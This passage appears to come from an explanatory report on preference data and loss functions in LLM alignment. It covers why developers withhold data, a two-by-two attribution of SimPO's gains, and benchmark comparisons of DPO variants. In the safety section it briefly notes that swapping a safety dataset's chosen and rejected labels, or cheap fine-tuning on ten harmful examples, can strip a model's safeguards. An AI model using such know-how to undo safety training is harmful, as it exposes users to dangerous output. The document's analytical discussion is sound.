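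Releasing preference pairs would undermine a developer's efforts to prevent distillation, because the file would contain its model's answers and judgements of which were better, and nobody would need an account to collect them. This is a reason to withhold pairs written or labelled by a current model, but not a description of the data. Explaining where its labels came from could even help a developer answer an accusation of distillation. Open-recipe projects can avoid the problem by choosing models with permissive licences, as the Allen Institute did when it used two Qwen models to write the pairs for Olmo 3.

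### Safety

Safety data contain dangerous material because the model has to learn what to avoid. More than half of the pairs in Llama 2's safety data contained at least one unsafe answer. In the lock example, an unwanted answer would do little harm. But if a user asks how to make a biological weapon, the rejected answer might contain accurate instructions, and this becomes more likely as models become more capable.

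People can also misuse the labels. Anyone who downloaded a safety dataset could swap its chosen and rejected answers and train an open-weight model to prefer the harmful ones. Publishing the labelling instructions carries a smaller risk. If they told labellers to reward lock-picking advice only when the user claimed to be a locksmith, users who read them would know to claim that they were locksmiths.

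Releasing preference data may not add much to these risks. In 2023 Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by training it further on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, so someone with bad intentions would have little need for 40,000 professionally labelled pairs. Anthropic evidently judged in 2022 that the benefits of releasing its harmlessness comparisons outweighed the risks, and it published them with a warning about their content. It might judge differently today, when its models know far more about dangerous subjects.

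Safety is a good reason to withhold detailed rules for borderline requests and preference pairs that contain seriously dangerous information. It doesn't explain why developers also withhold comparisons of poems, recipes and emails. Disclosing how many safety pairs a developer used, or who labelled them, would also pose little danger.

### Reputation

Preference data record how a company wants its model to handle controversial questions, such as abortion or how freely to discuss drugs. Anyone could search a public dataset for an embarrassing pair and share it without context. Some such pairs would be mistakes, given how often labellers disagree, but the company would still have to answer for them.

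A leak at Meta shows that internal guidelines can draw political scrutiny once they become public. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal document of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors which chatbot behaviour to treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products. It allowed chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document's authenticity and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. A US senator announced an investigation. The document set general standards and may not have been used as instructions for comparing answers, but labelling instructions raise similar questions.

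Working conditions can also embarrass a developer. In January 2023 *Time* reported that Kenyan workers labelling violent and sexual text for OpenAI earned less than $2 an hour. Their labels trained a tool for detecting such text, not a reward model, but a full account of preference data would also include the labellers' pay.

Embarrassment is a plausible motive, but it is an inference, because no developer is likely to give it as a reason. It doesn't justify withholding either the data or the description. Meta's rules changed because outsiders saw them, and similar mistakes in private instructions may last longer. Companies can also be open about contested choices when they want to be. In 2024, OpenAI published its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, and said it intended to use it as guidance for the people who label its data. Readers still can't check from such a document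 whether labellers followed it.

### Why a loss function is easier to give away

Almost none of these pressures apply to a loss function. It contains no private conversations or dangerous instructions, and no vendor has to approve its release. Legal review is probably also much faster for one equation than for a million comparisons.

A formula is also hard to own. US law doesn't allow patents on mathematical formulas as such, although a company can sometimes patent a particular use of one. Secrecy offers limited protection too, because researchers often move between companies and can remember an equation, whereas they couldn't memorise a million preference comparisons.

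Publishing a loss usually does little to harm a company's competitive position, since competitors still need data to use it with. Meta published its margin loss for Llama 2 but not the strength-of-preference ratings that the margin depends on. A company may even benefit when other people work on its formula. DeepSeek described GRPO, its reinforcement-learning algorithm, in a 2024 paper, and other researchers have since tested it and proposed many modifications, which DeepSeek is free to adopt. DeepSeek has not released the training data for R1, the model that made GRPO famous.

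Publishing also helps with recruitment, because many researchers want their work to be known. In late 2016, Apple, which had long kept its AI research secret, began letting its researchers publish, and press reports linked the change to its trouble hiring them. A paper on a new loss lets a company advertise its researchers' abilities while revealing little about its products. Nobody seems to have documented this motive for publishing preference losses in particular.

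These arguments hold only when the loss gives the company no important advantage. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training method along with its data, and any developer that found a much better loss would have the same commercial reason to keep it secret. The losses companies publish may therefore be the ones that matter least to their products.

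## What it takes to credit a gain to the method or to the data

A developer that releases a better model has often changed both the loss function and the data. To work out how much of the gain came from each, or from some other cause, researchers have to try each loss on each dataset. Even with one new loss and one new dataset, they need four trained models, because they also have to test the old loss and the old dataset. Meng and colleagues trained all four when they updated their SimPO results in July 2024, so their scores can serve as a worked example.

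### A two-by-two comparison

Let $Y(m,d)$ be the score of a model trained with method $m$ on data $d$. The old method and data are $m_0$ and $d_0$, and the new ones are $m_1$ and $d_1$. The effect of the method at fixed data is

$$\Delta_{\text{method}}(d) = Y(m_1,d) - Y(m_0,d)$$

and the effect of the data at a fixed method is

$$\Delta_{\text{data}}(m) = Y(m,d_1) - Y(m,d_0)$$

Each effect has two values, one for each setting of the other factor. The interaction measures how far apart the two values are:

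$$I = \Delta_{\text{method}}(d_1) - \Delta_{\text{method}}(d_0) = \Delta_{\text{data}}(m_1) - \Delta_{\text{data}}(m_0)$$

If $I$ is zero, the new method adds the same amount on either dataset. If $I$ is positive, making both changes together adds more than the sum of what each adds alone.

In the SimPO example, the old method is DPO and the new one is SimPO. Both start from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's chat model, and train on pairs of its own answers to UltraFeedback prompts. Meng and colleagues first used a reward model called PairRM to pick the best and worst answers, and later used a stronger one, ArmoRM. PairRM's picks are the "old labels" below, and ArmoRM's are the "new labels". The two reward models could pick different answers, so some of the pairs also differ in their text. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

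| | Old labels | New labels | Effect of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3 | 48.2 | +7.9 |
| SimPO | 44.7 | 53.7 | +9.0 |
| Effect of the loss | +4.4 | +5.5 | Interaction: +1.1 |

Going from DPO with the old labels to SimPO with the new ones adds 13.4 points. Changing the loss first gives it credit for 4.4 points and leaves 9.0 for the labels. Changing the labels first gives them 7.9 and leaves 5.5 for the loss. Neither order is more correct, so a common solution is to average the two, which gives 4.95 points to the loss and 8.45 to the labels. (Game theorists call this average the Shapley value.)

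The interaction of 1.1 points could easily be chance. Meng and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 1.4 points for win rates in the old-label experiments. If all four scores had independent errors of that size, the interaction would have a standard error of 2.8 points. The true standard error may be lower, because every model answered the same questions. But the 1.4 doesn't seem to include differences between training runs, since the table gives a similar figure (1.3) for Meta's chat model, which the researchers didn't train.

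### Results for all nine losses

On these figures, the labels earned nearly two-thirds of the credit. It would be wrong to conclude that data always matter more than losses, as the results for the other losses show. (R-DPO is DPO with a penalty for length, and RRHF is an older loss that ranks answers.)

| Loss | Old labels | New labels | Gain from new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 44.7 | 53.7 | 9.0 |
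| R-DPO | 41.1 | 48.0 | 6.9 |
| DPO | 40.3 | 48.2 | 7.9 |
| IPO | 35.6 | 46.8 | 11.2 |
| KTO | 33.1 | 34.1 | 1.0 |
| RRHF | 31.3 | 37.9 | 6.6 |
| CPO | 28.9 | 34.1 | 5.2 |
| ORPO | 28.5 | 38.1 | 9.6 |
| SLiC | 26.9 | 33.9 | 7.0 |

The new labels add between 1.0 and 11.2 points, depending on the loss. The gap between the best and worst loss is larger, at 17.8 points with the old labels and 19.8 with the new ones. A team using SLiC would therefore have gained far more by switching to SimPO than by relabelling its data.

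That comparison slightly understates the effect of the data, because the gap between the best and worst scores from nine losses will normally be larger than the gap between scores from two sets of labels. Some of the losses are also poor choices for this task. Among the four that do best with the new labels (SimPO, DPO, R-DPO and IPO), the gap between best and worst is 9.1 points with the old labels and 6.9 with the new, about the same as the gain from relabelling. The labels are also only one part of the data. Both datasets use the same prompts and the same model to write the answers, so the table can't show what better prompts would add.

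The ranking of the losses also depends on the labels. KTO beats ORPO by 4.6 points with the old labels and loses to it by 4.0 with the new ones. Meng and colleagues conclude that better data and a strong starting model reduce the differences between losses. The gap did shrink among the four leading losses, but it grew across all nine.

### Tuning and other causes

The settings also changed between the four runs, which the two-by-two table does not account for. SimPO has two settings of its own: $\beta$, which scales the reward, and $\gamma$, the margin by which the chosen answer should win. Meng and colleagues used $\beta = 2.5$ and $\gamma = 1.4$ with the old labels, but $\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 3$ with the new ones. Both new values lie outside the range they had searched before. They note in a footnote that a $\beta$ of around 10 can work better with Llama-3-Instruct, so SimPO might have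 scored more than 44.7 on the old labels with better settings. If it had scored 47, for example, the averaged credit would be 6.1 points for the loss and 7.3 for the labels.

The learning rate can matter even more. After users complained that the released SimPO model had become worse at other tasks, Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct at several learning rates, apparently with the new labels in every run.

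| Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2 | Mathematics (GSM8K) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO training | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| 0.0000004 | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| 0.0000005 | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| 0.000001 (released model) | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

The learning rate alone moves the AlpacaEval 2 score by 14.9 points, more than the new loss and the new labels add together. At the lowest rate, SimPO scores below DPO with either set of labels. The highest rate is best for chat but lowers the mathematics score by about 20 points, so a team that cared about both might choose the middle rate and never obtain the score of 53.7. Google's Gemma 2 model was much less sensitive to the learning rate. Across three rates, its AlpacaEval 2 score stayed between 71.0 and 72.4 and its mathematics score between 87.4 and 88.3.

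A researcher can't avoid this problem by using the same settings everywhere. Mahadik and Golebiowski (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, found that the best learning rate for DPO varies with the size of the model and that good settings for one dataset don't carry over to another. Keeping the old settings when the data change can therefore make the new data look worse than they are. A fairer comparison uses the best score for each combination,

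$$Y^*(m,d) = \max_h\, Y(m,d,h)$$

where $h$ stands for the settings and each combination gets the same number of attempts. Even the amount of data can be a setting. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute searched over the learning rate and the number of preference pairs together, because performance rose up to a point that depended on the task and then fell. It settled on 150,000 to 260,000 pairs, depending on the model.

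Methods being compared don't usually get the same number of tuning attempts. Meng and colleagues list three values of $\beta$ for DPO, 12 combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for SimPO, and four learning rates for each method. If they tried every combination, DPO had 12 attempts and SimPO had 48. Luck alone wouldn't explain SimPO's lead. If all the settings were equally good and each score had an independent error of 1.4 points, the best of 48 would beat the best of 12 by only about 0.8 points on average. A wider search can also find settings that really are better, but it doesn't guarantee a better result, since SLiC had 64 combinations and came last. *Pre-DPO* (2025) describes a more even search. It tunes the other settings at one learning rate, then tries four more learning rates on the two best results, which works out to 15 attempts for DPO and 20 for SimPO.

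Random seeds, which determine things like the order of the training examples, are another source of error. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model three times on easy counting problems, using the same recipe with different seeds, and test scores ranged from 70.0% to 77.7%. The spread was much smaller with a harder mix of problems. Testing the same model on a different machine changed its score by up to 2.3 points, about half of SimPO's lead over DPO with the old labels.

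The starting model can matter more than either the loss or the labels. When Meng and colleagues trained their own SFT model from Llama 3 8B and applied SimPO, it scored 22.0 on AlpacaEval 2. Meta's chat model scored 26.0 before SimPO and 44.7 after SimPO with the old labels. The starting model doesn't account for the whole difference between 22.0 and 44.7, because the chat model was also trained on answers it generated itself. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) suggests that these two causes interact, because the kind of answers a model needs changes during alignment training.

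Finally, the split depends on the benchmark. The table below repeats the DPO and SimPO calculation for five measures.

| Measure | Credit to the loss | Credit to the labels | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 4.95 | 8.45 | +1.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | 1.3 | 8.3 | −2.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 1.25 | 2.65 | +0.1 |
| GSM8K | 1.0 | 4.8 | +0.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 4.6 | 0.2 | +5.8 |

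With the new labels, DPO and SimPO tie at 47.5 on raw win rate, so SimPO's remaining advantage on AlpacaEval 2 comes entirely from the length correction. On TruthfulQA, nearly all the credit goes to the loss, but only because the new labels raise SimPO's score by 3.2 points and lower DPO's by 2.7. The TruthfulQA results are also less reliable than the others because UltraFeedback contains the benchmark's questions.

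Averaging over benchmarks doesn't solve this. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a study of cheaper ways to collect preference data, found that scores changed about ten times as much on AlpacaEval 2 as on its other benchmarks, so AlpacaEval 2 dominated the average.

### Why one reported score is not enough

Suppose Meng and colleagues had published only two of the four scores, 40.3 for DPO with the old labels and 53.7 for SimPO with the new ones. Readers would know the total gain was 13.4 points but not which of these situations had produced it. All but the last are invented.

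| Situation | New loss, old data | Old loss, new data | Credit to the loss | Credit to the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the loss helps | 53.7 | 40.3 | 13.4 | 0 |
| Only the data help | 40.3 | 53.7 | 0 | 13.4 |
| Each helps only with the other | 40.3 | 40.3 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| The loss does harm and the data hide it | 36.3 | 57.7 | −4.0 | 17.4 |
| Actual results | 44.7 | 48.2 | 4.95 | 8.45 |

Statisticians call the split unidentifiable, meaning the available results fit more than one answer. A larger test set or a more reliable judge would measure the 13.4 more precisely but would not help divide it. The fourth situation should worry developers most, because they would keep a harmful loss function and might recommend it to others.

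If readers also knew that SimPO scored 44.7 with the old labels, they could calculate the effect of changing the loss on the old labels (4.4) and the effect of changing the labels under SimPO (9.0). They still couldn't tell whether SimPO outperformed DPO on the new labels, which is what someone using those labels would want to know.

If a developer reports a single score for a new model, readers don't know the total gain. Finding the cause of a gain is harder when the developer made several changes, because a full comparison of $k$ changes, each with an old and a new version, takes $2^k$ trained models. A developer that changed its starting model, prompts, labels, loss and learning rate would need 32 models, or 96 with three seeds each. Companies are unlikely to do that with their largest models, but they could test the most important combinations on smaller ones.

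Outsiders can fill in the missing cells only if they have both the loss and the data. If only the loss is published, they can test it on their own data, but the result may differ on the developer's data. Meng and colleagues released both sets of preference pairs, about 61,800 rows each, along with models trained with each loss. Anyone who doubts the 4.95 and 8.45 figures can therefore rerun the experiment with equal tuning and several seeds.

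### When the method makes its own data

So far, "method" has meant a loss function applied to a fixed set of pairs. During online training, the model generates new answers and a reward model or other labeller judges them, so changing the method also changes the data. Some cells of the two-by-two table then make little sense, because there is no "old data" for the new method to use.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested how far the effects of the method and the data can be separated. They trained models of 770 million parameters with the IPO loss, either on fixed pairs (offline) or on new answers from the model being trained (online). Online training did better on all four datasets. They then saved every pair from an online run and trained a new model on those pairs with the same loss.

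When trained on the pairs in their original order, the new model matched the online one. This had to happen, because both started from the same model and were trained on the same data in the same order. Shuffling the pairs slightly did no harm, but shuffling them more removed most of the advantage, except on the Chatbot Arena data.

It isn't obvious whether this is an effect of the method or of the data. The loss and the pairs stayed the same, and only the order of the pairs changed. The formula for the loss doesn't account for order, because it averages over the dataset. Order could count as a property of the data, or as part of the method, since online training produces answers in the right order. Tang and colleagues say the division between online and offline is often inaccurate, because an offline method with continually updated data is effectively online. The importance of order also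 depended on the loss. With a simpler loss that only trains the model to imitate the better answer, the shuffled pairs worked about as well as online training.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) notes that most "online" versions of DPO are only partly online, since they collect a new batch of data after each model update. Changing the data can also make one loss behave like another. Pan and colleagues show mathematically that, in the online setting they study, DPO effectively reduces to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers.

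A loss can also select data without appearing to. The reinforcement-learning algorithm GRPO, for example, gives each answer a training weight of

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward and the mean and standard deviation cover all the answers to the same problem. If the model gets a problem right every time, or wrong every time, each reward equals the mean and the problem teaches it nothing. GRPO therefore ignores problems that are too easy or too hard for the model at that moment.

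Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found that this filtering of training problems explains most of GRPO's advantage over Reinforce, a simpler algorithm. On three mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 53.9% with Reinforce and 56.3% with GRPO. Reinforce reached 56.4% once the researchers removed the problems whose answers were all right or all wrong. GRPO's division by the standard deviation made little difference.

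Chaudhry tested whether filtering alone could explain GRPO's advantage over a simpler method, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, by giving both the same filtered problems. The simpler method samples many answers, keeps the correct ones and trains the model to imitate them. Chaudhry registered the predictions before training and expected filtering to close most of the gap between the two methods. But on a filtered set of 73 problems, GRPO scored 77.8% and the simpler method 66.9%, slightly less than the 69.6% it had scored on the unfiltered set.

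When the simpler method collected new answers from the improving model in three rounds, it closed 3.2 points, or about 30%, of its 10.9-point gap with GRPO. That gain isn't purely due to fresher data, because the method also trained for more steps. The remaining 7.7 points reflect several differences, including GRPO's use of wrong answers, its higher learning rate and its 300 data updates instead of three. Papers often explain such a gap without separating the causes. *AsyncWebRL* (2026), on training web-browsing agents, attributes GRPO's lead over another method mainly to learning from below-average attempts, but acknowledges that no controlled experiment isolates this effect.

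The two GRPO studies are hard to compare. Xiong and colleagues drew on about 860,000 problems and kept collecting new answers with every method. Chaudhry used at most 100 problems, and the simpler method in that study barely improved on the untrained model. Both studies used problems with checkable answers instead of human preferences, but any method that chooses or generates its own training examples, including online DPO, raises the same difficulty.

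Sometimes even offline losses can't use the same data, because most of them need pairs and KTO doesn't. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) used a set of 951 good and 920 bad answers. KTO could use all 1,871, but only 614 prompts had answers of both kinds, which gave 742 pairs for DPO, ORPO and SimPO. Comparing KTO with DPO on this set therefore changes the loss, the format and the amount of data together.

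### When the question has no single answer

If the interaction is close to zero, the order of the changes doesn't matter and the split between method and data is clear, at least for those two losses, those two datasets and that benchmark. A large interaction makes the average misleading. For example, Meng and colleagues added length normalisation, one of SimPO's main ingredients, to DPO in two of their Mistral setups. These are the length-controlled win rates:

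| | UltraFeedback's own pairs | Pairs written by Mistral's chat model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| DPO with length normalisation | 21.0 | 21.7 |
| Effect of length normalisation | +5.9 | −5.1 |

Length normalisation helped a lot in the first setup and hurt in the second, so the average effect of 0.4 points is misleading. Meng and colleagues plausibly attribute the difference to length bias, which is strong in the first set of pairs, whereas chosen and rejected answers in the second are about equally long. The starting models also differed, so the data may not be the only cause. If the method works by correcting a fault in the data, it makes little sense to ask how much of the 5.9 points is due to the method.

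The same is true of data quality. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) criticises earlier work for treating quality as a property of the data alone and overlooking the model, the training settings and the loss. The new labels in the SimPO example added 11.2 points with IPO and 1.0 with KTO, so a developer could not report a single value for them.

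When the method produces the data, researchers also have to agree on what counts as method and what counts as data before the question has a single answer. They could count all the answers that an online method generates as part of the method, which is reasonable for someone deciding whether to use it. Or they could save the answers and test them with other losses, as Tang and colleagues did, to learn why the method works. The two approaches can give different amounts of credit without either being wrong.

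More practical questions are easier to answer because they don't require dividing the 13.4-point gain between method and data. In the SimPO example, a team that has only the old labels can expect to gain about 4.4 points by switching from DPO to SimPO, and a team that wants to keep DPO can expect to gain about 7.9 from the new labels.

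## What experiments find when only the loss or only the data changes

Few researchers train all the models needed to tell how much of a gain comes from the loss and how much from the data. More often they hold one fixed and vary the other, which shows how much the loss matters on one dataset, or how much the dataset matters under one loss. Some of these experiments suggest that losses matter more than data, although people cite such experiments as evidence for the opposite.

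### Twenty losses on the same mathematics problems

Li ran the largest test of DPO variants, training a Qwen 2.5 model of 1.5 billion parameters with 20 losses from the DPO family, five times each with different random seeds. The preference pairs, which the model generated itself, and the 1,319 test problems all came from GSM8K. Eleven variants scored higher than DPO on average and eight scored lower. These are some of them:

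| Loss | Mean accuracy (%) | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.5 | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8 | – | – |
| AlphaPO | 41.7 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two losses were equally good. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, but over 19 comparisons that rule would produce about one false alarm on average. Li divided 0.05 by 19 (the Bonferroni correction) and required a p-value below 0.0026. Only SimPO differed from DPO by this standard, and it did worse. Li concludes that researchers have been working on the wrong part of the problem, and compares the result to a 2018 study of image generators called GANs, which found that most variants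 did no better than the original under equal conditions.

This test could easily miss a useful improvement. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs. With five runs each, a variant whose scores varied that much would need a lead of about 6 points to pass. ORPO's 4.1-point lead may be real, and it would matter to anyone choosing a loss. Li states that the design has an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point effect, which is inconsistent with these standard deviations. The experiment showed neither that any variant beats DPO nor that they are all equally good.

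A software fault also kept the training examples in the same order regardless of the seed, and 12 of the 20 variants ended all five runs with identical training losses. Li fixed the fault and retrained DPO, IPO, KTO, SimPO and supervised fine-tuning three times each. DPO's standard deviation fell to 0.6 points, and IPO now led DPO by 3.2 points. IPO's worst run (52.0%) beat DPO's best (49.6%). Three runs per method is a small sample, but the retraining is better evidence than the original 100 runs, and it suggests that at least one variant beats DPO on this task.

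### Why SimPO went from last to first

Li also compared a smaller set of methods on models of four sizes. These are their GSM8K scores (IPO has no result at 3 billion parameters):

| Method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
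| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |

SimPO ranks last at the three smaller model sizes and first at the largest. Li attributes the reversal to model size. The 7-billion-parameter runs also used LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources by training only a small set of added weights, but LoRA made little difference at 3 billion parameters.

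Much of the reversal comes from how Li marked the answers. The scores above count an answer only if it appears in the required format, which is why the 3-billion-parameter model seems to do so badly. With a more lenient check, it scores 62.9% before any training. At 7 billion parameters, DPO leads under the lenient check with 85.0%, followed by IPO (83.1%), KTO (82.5%), SimPO (81.0%) and supervised fine-tuning (80.3%). SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO under the strict check is also small, since a test of this length gives each score a standard error of about 1 point.

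SimPO's poor results on small models may be due to its settings. Li says the 20 variants ran with their published defaults, but lists SimPO's $\beta$ as 0.1, a common value for DPO. Meng and colleagues used 2.5 or 10. SimPO needs a larger $\beta$ because it averages log-probabilities over an answer's tokens, which makes them much smaller. Suppose the chosen answer's tokens are on average 2.7 times as likely as the rejected answer's, a log-probability difference of 1. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and the target margin $\gamma$ at 0.5, the value inside SimPO's logistic function is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. The loss therefore treats the pair as misranked, even though the model ranks it correctly by a wide margin. The same settings worked well at 7 billion parameters, though, so they can't be the whole explanation.

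Li found almost no differences between methods on other tests. At 1.5 billion parameters, five methods scored between 26.5% and 27.0% on MATH, a harder mathematics benchmark, and averaged between 59.0% and 59.5% on three general reasoning tests. Training on school mathematics had barely changed the general average, which was 59.3% beforehand, so those three tests were unlikely to show whether one loss was better than another.

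From these results, Li estimates that model size accounts for about 50 points, the type of training for 10, online rather than offline training for 9 and the loss for 1. Li advises developers to work on better data, larger models or another type of training instead of new losses. But Li never varied the quality of the preference data, so the experiment provides no evidence for the advice about data, which may still be good. The 10 points for type of training may include a data effect, because supervised fine-tuning used correct reference solutions while the preference losses used the model's own answers.

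### Comparisons that tuned each loss

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned their losses instead of relying on defaults. They compared eight, trying at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each. On an easy task, summarising Reddit posts with a 3-billion-parameter model, seven of the eight won 90% to 93% of comparisons and the eighth won 87%. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback, where the losses differed more. These are the Arena-Hard win rates, with margins of error of up to about 2 points:

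| Loss | Type | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | Pairwise | 21.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 20.9 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 19.1 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 19.0 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 17.3 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 15.2 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 15.1 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 13.5 |
| SFT model, before preference training | – | 2.6 |

A pairwise loss, such as DPO, depends only on the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. A pointwise loss raises the chosen answer's score and independently lowers the rejected answer's. All four pairwise losses beat all four pointwise ones. There are 70 ways to divide eight losses into two groups of four, so the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 70. The same division appeared with Mistral 7B but was unclear with a 3-billion-parameter model.

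Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of a model's capacity by continuing to adjust pairs it already ranks correctly. The model has capacity to spare on an easy task and too little on a very hard one with either type of loss, so pointwise and pairwise losses should differ mainly on tasks of moderate difficulty. Their results fit this pattern, but they also used those results to develop the explanation.

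Gorbatovski and colleagues also found that some apparent differences between losses, as originally published, come from the rest of the training recipe. ORPO originally combined supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage, and in that form it scored 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2. When the researchers did the supervised fine-tuning first and kept only the preference part of the loss, it scored 24.1%, slightly above DPO's 23.4%. Adding a tuned $\beta$ to ASFT, which originally had none, raised its win rate on the summarisation task by 43.4 points.

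Google's benchmark is larger but less tightly controlled. In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) tested 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs on 2-billion-parameter Gemma models. For each algorithm, they searched over three settings with three values each. They name IPO, DPO, Reinforce, GRPO and best-of-N cloning as the consistent leaders. Best-of-N cloning trains a model to imitate the best of several answers. The table shows how often the algorithms based directly on preferences beat the SFT model, according to a 7-billion-parameter judge.

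| Loss | Summarisation (%) | Helpfulness and harmlessness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| GPO | 64 | 49 |
| KTO | 57 | 59 |
| EXO | 51 | 48 |
| SLiC | 48 | 52 |

IPO does not seem to lead consistently here. It ties with DPO on summarisation but barely beats the SFT model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Each win rate comes from 200 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3 points, so the drop from 69% to 51% is very unlikely to be due to chance.

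The judge's errors probably hide some differences between the algorithms. Spangher and colleagues estimate that the judge is right 70% of the time. If it were equally likely to err on every pair, true win rates of 60% and 70% would appear as 54% and 58%. High rewards also did not always mean good answers. One model answered a request for a summary by repeating the fragment "increa" dozens of times.

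The benchmark also doesn't hold the preference data fixed. Its version of DPO is online, so its results may partly reflect fresher data. The runs do share the starting model, the prompts and the reward model for each task.

In both tuned comparisons, several preference losses did clearly worse than DPO, and none did clearly better across the tasks. A researcher who already uses DPO would probably gain little by switching to another of these losses, while one who uses a pointwise loss might gain several points by switching to DPO.

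### Fourteen datasets under one loss

For experiments that vary the data, the best starting point is the set of DPO runs on 14 datasets in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. Ivison and colleagues started from the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model, counted two ways of scoring UltraFeedback separately and averaged the results over six kinds of skill. The SFT model scored 56.8 before preference training. These are nine of the 14 results:

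| Dataset | Pairs | Source of the preferences | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | 34,269 | Website visitors | 51.5 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 20,465 | Website visitors | 54.7 |
| AlpacaFarm (human) | 9,686 | People | 56.2 |
| SHP-2 | 500,000 | Votes on online posts | 56.9 |
| AlpacaFarm (GPT-4) | 19,465 | GPT-4 | 56.9 |
| HelpSteer | 9,270 | People | 58.0 |
| Anthropic's 2022 data | 158,530 | People | 58.1 |
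| Nectar | 180,099 | A model | 59.2 |
| UltraFeedback (aspect scores) | 60,908 | GPT-4 | 61.0 |

The best and worst datasets are 9.5 points apart, or 4.8 without the two Chatbot Arena datasets, which mainly reduced safety scores. The number of pairs doesn't explain the results. HelpSteer did as well as Anthropic's data with about a seventeenth as many pairs, and half a million pairs from SHP-2 improved the SFT model by only 0.1 points.

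The datasets with model-made labels generally did better than those with human labels, but their prompts and answers also differ. The two AlpacaFarm datasets offer a closer comparison, and there the one labeled by GPT-4 led by only 0.7 points, even with twice as many pairs. Training on UltraFeedback improved the SFT model by 4.2 points, and half of that gain came from the truthfulness score, even though the researchers used a version without the TruthfulQA questions.

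Ivison and colleagues also compared DPO with PPO on five of the datasets, cutting the larger ones to the same size. For PPO, they trained a reward model on the same pairs that DPO used.

| Dataset | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| Anthropic's 2022 data | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
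| UltraFeedback (aspect scores) | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

This table shows results from one experiment that varied both factors and kept the starting model and benchmarks the same. The best and worst datasets are 6.3 points apart under either method, while PPO leads by 0.7 points on average. The differences are larger for particular skills, with PPO scoring 2.9 points higher on coding and 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. Some of PPO's lead may also come from the data, because PPO trains on new answers.

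In Google's benchmark, by contrast, DPO did better than PPO, winning 69% of comparisons on both tasks above, against 58% and 59% for PPO. The benchmark used online DPO and much smaller models, and either difference could explain the disagreement. The 0.7 figure is therefore not a reliable basis for choosing between the two methods.

### How UltraMix beat the datasets it came from

*When Data is the Algorithm* covers newer models and tests whether carefully selected pairs can beat a whole dataset. Its researchers used DPO to train two SFT models, based on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with the same settings for every dataset. They averaged the scores over 14 benchmarks. One dataset is named after the ORPO loss but was used here for DPO.

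| Training data | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| ORPO dataset | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| Tülu 3 mixture | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| UltraMix, first version (170,000 pairs) | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| UltraMix, second version (187,000 pairs) | 55.4 | 61.6 |
| UltraMix, final version (190,000 pairs) | 56.0 | 62.1 |

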